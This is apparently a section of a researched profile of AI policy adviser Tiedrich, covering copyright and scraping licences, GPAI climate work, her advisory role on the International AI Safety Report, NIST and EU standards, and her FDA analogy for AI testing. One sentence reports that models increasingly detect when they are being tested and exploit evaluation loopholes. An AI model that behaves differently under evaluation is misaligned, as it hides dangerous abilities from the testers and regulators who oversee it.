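Website owners have long sued scrapers on many legal theories, as Ropes & Gray's *Web scraping in the age of AI* (2026) recounts. In the United States, the main copyright question is now whether AI training is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

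On September 29, 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool was not fair use. But the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots. In June 2025 two trial judges in California had found fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though the judge in the Meta case said such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, as Authors Alliance reported in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*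 (2026).

This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to sign licences, since either could lose in court. If developers clearly won, they would have much less reason to pay for public data, and standard terms would matter mainly for private data like the hospital's scans. If rights holders won, developers would need far more licences, and standard terms would become much more useful.

### Who wrote the OECD paper?

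APCO calls Tiedrich the paper's lead author in its biography of her, while Analysis Group says she co-authored it as an OECD consultant. The EconPapers catalogue lists only the OECD as author. That doesn't contradict the biographies, because organisations often publish work drafted by staff and consultants under their own name. In its summary, the OECD credits the reviews and workshops of the GPAI IP project, which Tiedrich co-chaired with Yann Dietrich, but doesn't say who wrote the text.

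Her March 2024 article is better evidence of her influence. The paper's four proposals match four of the five tools she had recommended in the article eleven months earlier, and the two define scraping similarly. But the OECD's working party had already discussed the subject by then, so some of the ideas may have come from there, and it is safer to describe her as a co-author.

Analysis Group also says all 44 member countries adopted the paper. According to the OECD's summary, GPAI "approved and released" it on January 30, 2025. Approving a policy paper for release doesn't commit a country to carrying out its proposals.

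### RAISE and the environment

Tiedrich also co-chaired GPAI's project on AI, climate and biodiversity, called RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment). The climate committee she was co-leading in November 2022 was probably the same body under an earlier name.

GPAI's work on climate had started without her. Its responsible AI group published a report on climate change and AI in 2021, with the research network Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate. A report on biodiversity followed in November 2022. She was a co-lead by then, but she may not have written any of it.

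Her licensing work was useful here. The climate report had argued that sharing data could improve AI tools for jobs such as mapping heat in cities and tracking emissions. A city that wants a heat map may need temperature readings from a power company, which raises the same questions about ownership and permitted use as the hospital's scans. In 2022 the IP committee planned to help GPAI's climate group find suitable licence terms.

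The climate report also covered the harm AI can do, through the electricity it uses and through applications such as oil exploration. Tiedrich took up the same problem in *Can AI help save the planet?*, a November 2022 article she wrote with Keith Strier, Johannes Leon Kirnberger and Celine Caira. According to her OECD profile, the article is about AI computing's good and bad effects on the planet. These effects are hard to add up. If a model helps an office building use less heating, the developer may know how much electricity the training took, but only the building's owner knows how much heating it saved. Both GPAI reports and the article came out before ChatGPT and the boom in data centre construction that followed.

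## What part has she had in AI safety and standards work, and what does she argue?

The licensing and climate projects dealt with specific problems that AI causes or might help solve. Since 2024 Tiedrich has also worked on the more general problem of how governments and companies can tell whether an AI system is safe enough to use. She has mostly worked as an adviser and reviewer, so her own opinions are easier to find in her talks and interviews than in the documents she advised on.

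### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where thirty countries agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the review. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that also writes code. The review summarises research on what these systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well the available precautions work.

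According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than thirty people wrote the latest full edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to the Senior Advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used the ones they thought appropriate. They had full discretion over the content, so Senior Advisers could suggest changes but not require them.

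According to the contributor lists, Tiedrich was a Senior Adviser to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) and to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). She also advised on two shorter updates in autumn 2025, the *First Key Update* on new capabilities and the *Second Key Update* on safeguards (both by Bengio, Clare and colleagues).

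| Edition | Date | Number of Senior Advisers | Tiedrich's listed affiliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | 26 | Duke |
| First full report | January 2025 | 32 | Duke |
| First key update | October 2025 | 23 | Maryland and Duke |
| Second key update | November 2025 | 23 | Maryland and Duke |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 24 | Duke |

Sixteen people, including Tiedrich, are on all five lists. Most of the advisers are computer scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and she is unusual in having spent most of her career practicing law. The lists don't show what she suggested, so outsiders can't tell how much she changed. The University of Maryland described her as guiding and helping to lead the work, which seems too strong for somebody who comments on a draft. She also helped present the results in February 2026, when she moderated a panel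 of ministers and researchers at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Bengio's team launched the new edition.

The report makes no policy recommendations, and according to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups. The contributors to the January 2025 edition also wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, some of them major. The 2026 edition's conclusion that safety testing before release has become harder, for example, may therefore not be Tiedrich's own view.

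The 2026 edition dropped two of the subjects she had worked on most, copyright infringement (the subject of her OECD scraping paper) and the environment (the subject of RAISE). Both had sections in the January 2025 edition. After a consultation, Bengio's team narrowed the new edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, which also excluded bias and privacy. The team wanted to complement other assessments of these broader concerns, including the work of a new UN scientific panel, and there's no sign that the decision was a judgment on her work. The 2026 edition still has about fifty pages on risk management, which is close to her interest in standards.

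### NIST, the consortium and the EU code

NIST, where Tiedrich was senior AI adviser, issues voluntary standards and does not regulate AI companies. In slides from July 2025, NIST (2025) emphasises that it works closely with industry and other government agencies.

Her biographies don't give dates for her NIST post, but she was probably in it in late 2024 and had left by early November 2025. Duke University and the World Policy Conference's biography both describe the post as current. The conference biography also calls the EU's AI Office "newly established", which suggests that it dates from 2024. When she spoke at the conference in December 2024, she said she wasn't speaking for the US government, a disclaimer that makes most sense if she was advising part of it. By November 5, 2025, the University of Maryland was describing the NIST role as previous, and APCO and Analysis Group now do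 the same. Her start date and duties remain unclear.

Tiedrich is also said to have been Duke's principal investigator in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations that NIST created to help the institute, which was then its new centre for testing advanced models. The member list from NIST (2024) confirms that Duke belonged but names only organisations, so it doesn't show who represented the university. The claim is plausible because another member, the University of South Dakota, had a principal investigator, the head of its computer science department, according to its *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. His job was to take part in working groups on subjects such as risk management and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. If Tiedrich had the same title, she probably represented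 Duke in the consortium rather than ran a large research project.

Her biographies also differ on her role in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office "selected" her for the working group according to the conference biography and "appointed" her according to APCO, while Analysis Group says only that she participated. The office had invited applications in summer 2024 from developers, academics, civil society groups and others, and nearly a thousand participants joined the process. It separately chose a few independent experts, including Bengio and Marietje Schaake (another Senior Adviser to the safety report), to chair the groups and write the drafts. "Participated" is the best word for Tiedrich, because "appointed" makes her role sound more like that of the chairs.

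### Why a law needs tests

Tiedrich mainly argues that a law on AI achieves little until people know how to check whether anyone is obeying it. According to the University of Maryland's 2026 profile of her, she thinks rules depend on testing frameworks, evaluation systems, shared standards and assurance, which means ways for institutions to establish that a developer has followed the rules. She said a law "doesn't help as much" when nobody knows how to implement it.

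Suppose a law requires software that sorts patients in an emergency department to be "accurate". The developer needs to know which patients to test it on, and how many missed heart attacks are too many. A standard can specify both. The hospital then needs a reason to believe the results, perhaps a report from an independent laboratory. Without standards or evidence of this kind, even a careful developer may spend a lot of money on the wrong tests, while others can call their software accurate with little risk of being proved wrong.

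Her best evidence is the EU's AI Act. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders*, a February 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, she counted the Act's tiers of risk as a strength. The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk systems before and after they go on sale, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. But the technical standards it relies on were still unfinished, and many companies, including small ones, found the Act too burdensome. The EU had proposed delaying parts of it.

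The same example also supports a different conclusion, that it may work better to pass a law early and allow time for the standards than to wait until they are ready. Europe's standards bodies were writing these standards because the Act needed them. Without a law, developers have less reason to agree on a test that some of them will fail. Illinois may become another example. In July 2026 its governor signed a law requiring AI labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other US state requires, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Auditors now have paying customers for methods that hardly anyone had needed before.

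According to the Maryland profile, the limits of law are also a central idea in Tiedrich's chapter "US Artificial Intelligence Regulation" in Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. It follows chapters on the EU by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and on the UK by Oliver Ritchie. Springer released the book on June 6, 2026, four days after President Trump signed a new executive order on advanced AI, so she almost certainly finished the chapter before he signed the order.

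### What existing law can do

Tiedrich argues that people harmed by AI can sue under existing laws. "To bring a lawsuit, you don't need a new AI law," she told the University of Maryland. If a bank's software rejects applicants because of their race, discrimination law applies much as it would to a human loan officer. She also cites consumer protection and copyright law, and notes that cases about harm linked to conversations with AI are beginning to reach the courts. Congress has also passed one narrower law that applies to AI, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

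Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute, made a similar point in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. She said existing regulators already had authority over AI in lending and employment, so her institute could concentrate on the underlying models. But existing law is weakest on those models. Someone refused a loan knows which bank to sue, but if a general-purpose model helps a stranger write malware, it is much less clear that its developer has broken any law.

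Tiedrich accepts that there are gaps. She told The Regulatory Review that the United States has no broad federal law on privacy or AI, so people often have to rely on differing state laws, which makes rights harder to enforce and compliance more expensive. By the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count, states had enacted 150 of nearly 1,200 AI bills by July 2026. Lawsuits also usually come after the damage, which is a serious weakness if the damage might be a biological attack.

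She is cautious about what Congress should do. She said only that views differ on whether policymakers should clarify how laws such as copyright apply to AI. She once served on the Biden campaign's policy committee, but in the interview she described the Trump administration's "minimally burdensome" approach without criticising it.

### Different laws, shared tests

In her talk at the World Policy Conference (2024), Tiedrich said countries would pass different AI laws and were entitled to, because laws have to fit their societies. She still wanted some harmonisation, and thought international organisations were doing much of the work towards it. The G7 countries, for instance, had agreed a voluntary code of conduct and were working with the OECD on a way to monitor it. She also told companies to expect change, including from Trump, who had just won the election and would revoke Biden's main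 executive order on AI five weeks later.

Shared tests could make these differences easier to manage. Suppose a developer measures how much its model helps with cyberattacks. One country requires the result by law and another only requests it, but the developer can give both the same report. If each country invents its own test, the developer has to run them all, and nobody can easily compare the results.

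This works best where governments fear the same thing. Hardly any government wants a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas. Political content is much harder, since the US administration wants its agencies to use "ideologically unbiased" AI and China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A model that met one of these requirements might well fail the other. Harmonisation probably has a better chance on security and accuracy than on political content.

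### Is AI like a prescription drug?

Tiedrich compares the system she wants for AI with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Few patients understand the chemistry of their pills, but she argues that they trust the pills because a system of testing, review and oversight exists, and that AI needs something similar.

This comparison explains well why testing matters, but people also trust drugs because a company can't sell a new one in the United States until the FDA approves it. If trials were voluntary, a company with a bad result could keep quiet and sell the drug anyway. Congress began requiring proof of safety before sale in 1938 and proof that drugs work in 1962, and companies now run large controlled trials mainly because they need them for approval. The comparison therefore supports binding rules more than voluntary ones.

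AI tests are also less reliable than drug trials, partly because a model, unlike a pill, can behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. A drug trial also usually concerns one disease, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses. These difficulties strengthen Tiedrich's case for investing in tests, but they also make it risky to postpone all binding rules until the tests are good.

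Others have used the comparison to argue for checks before release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) studied the FDA as a model for examining AI before it reaches the market. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which developers would release potentially dangerous models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

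The order Trump signed on June 2 didn't go that far. Developers may give the government up to a month to examine their most advanced models before release, but officials have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), notes that the order still sets up a substantial framework, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency.

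Tiedrich answers the objection about approval by arguing that the same infrastructure serves both voluntary and compulsory systems. Governments can develop tests and standards first, then decide whether to require them. This is a good reason to start on the tests while politicians are still arguing. But the comparison with drugs still fails, because the FDA's tests get much of their force from a power that she leaves optional.

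Events in the United States since June have been awkward for both sides of this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that the government's AI safety agency had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May. But the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August and still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In a July commentary, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that models were being evaluated and held back without anyone knowing what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. OpenAI had reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Cato concluded that the government might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. If so, developers face some of the pressure of a binding system without the shared, public standards that Tiedrich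 wants.

The European Commission is the sole enforcer of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). This is weaker than drug regulation because developers don't need the Commission's approval before release. But a developer whose model breaks the rules risks losing the European market, while the US federal government can only ask it to wait.
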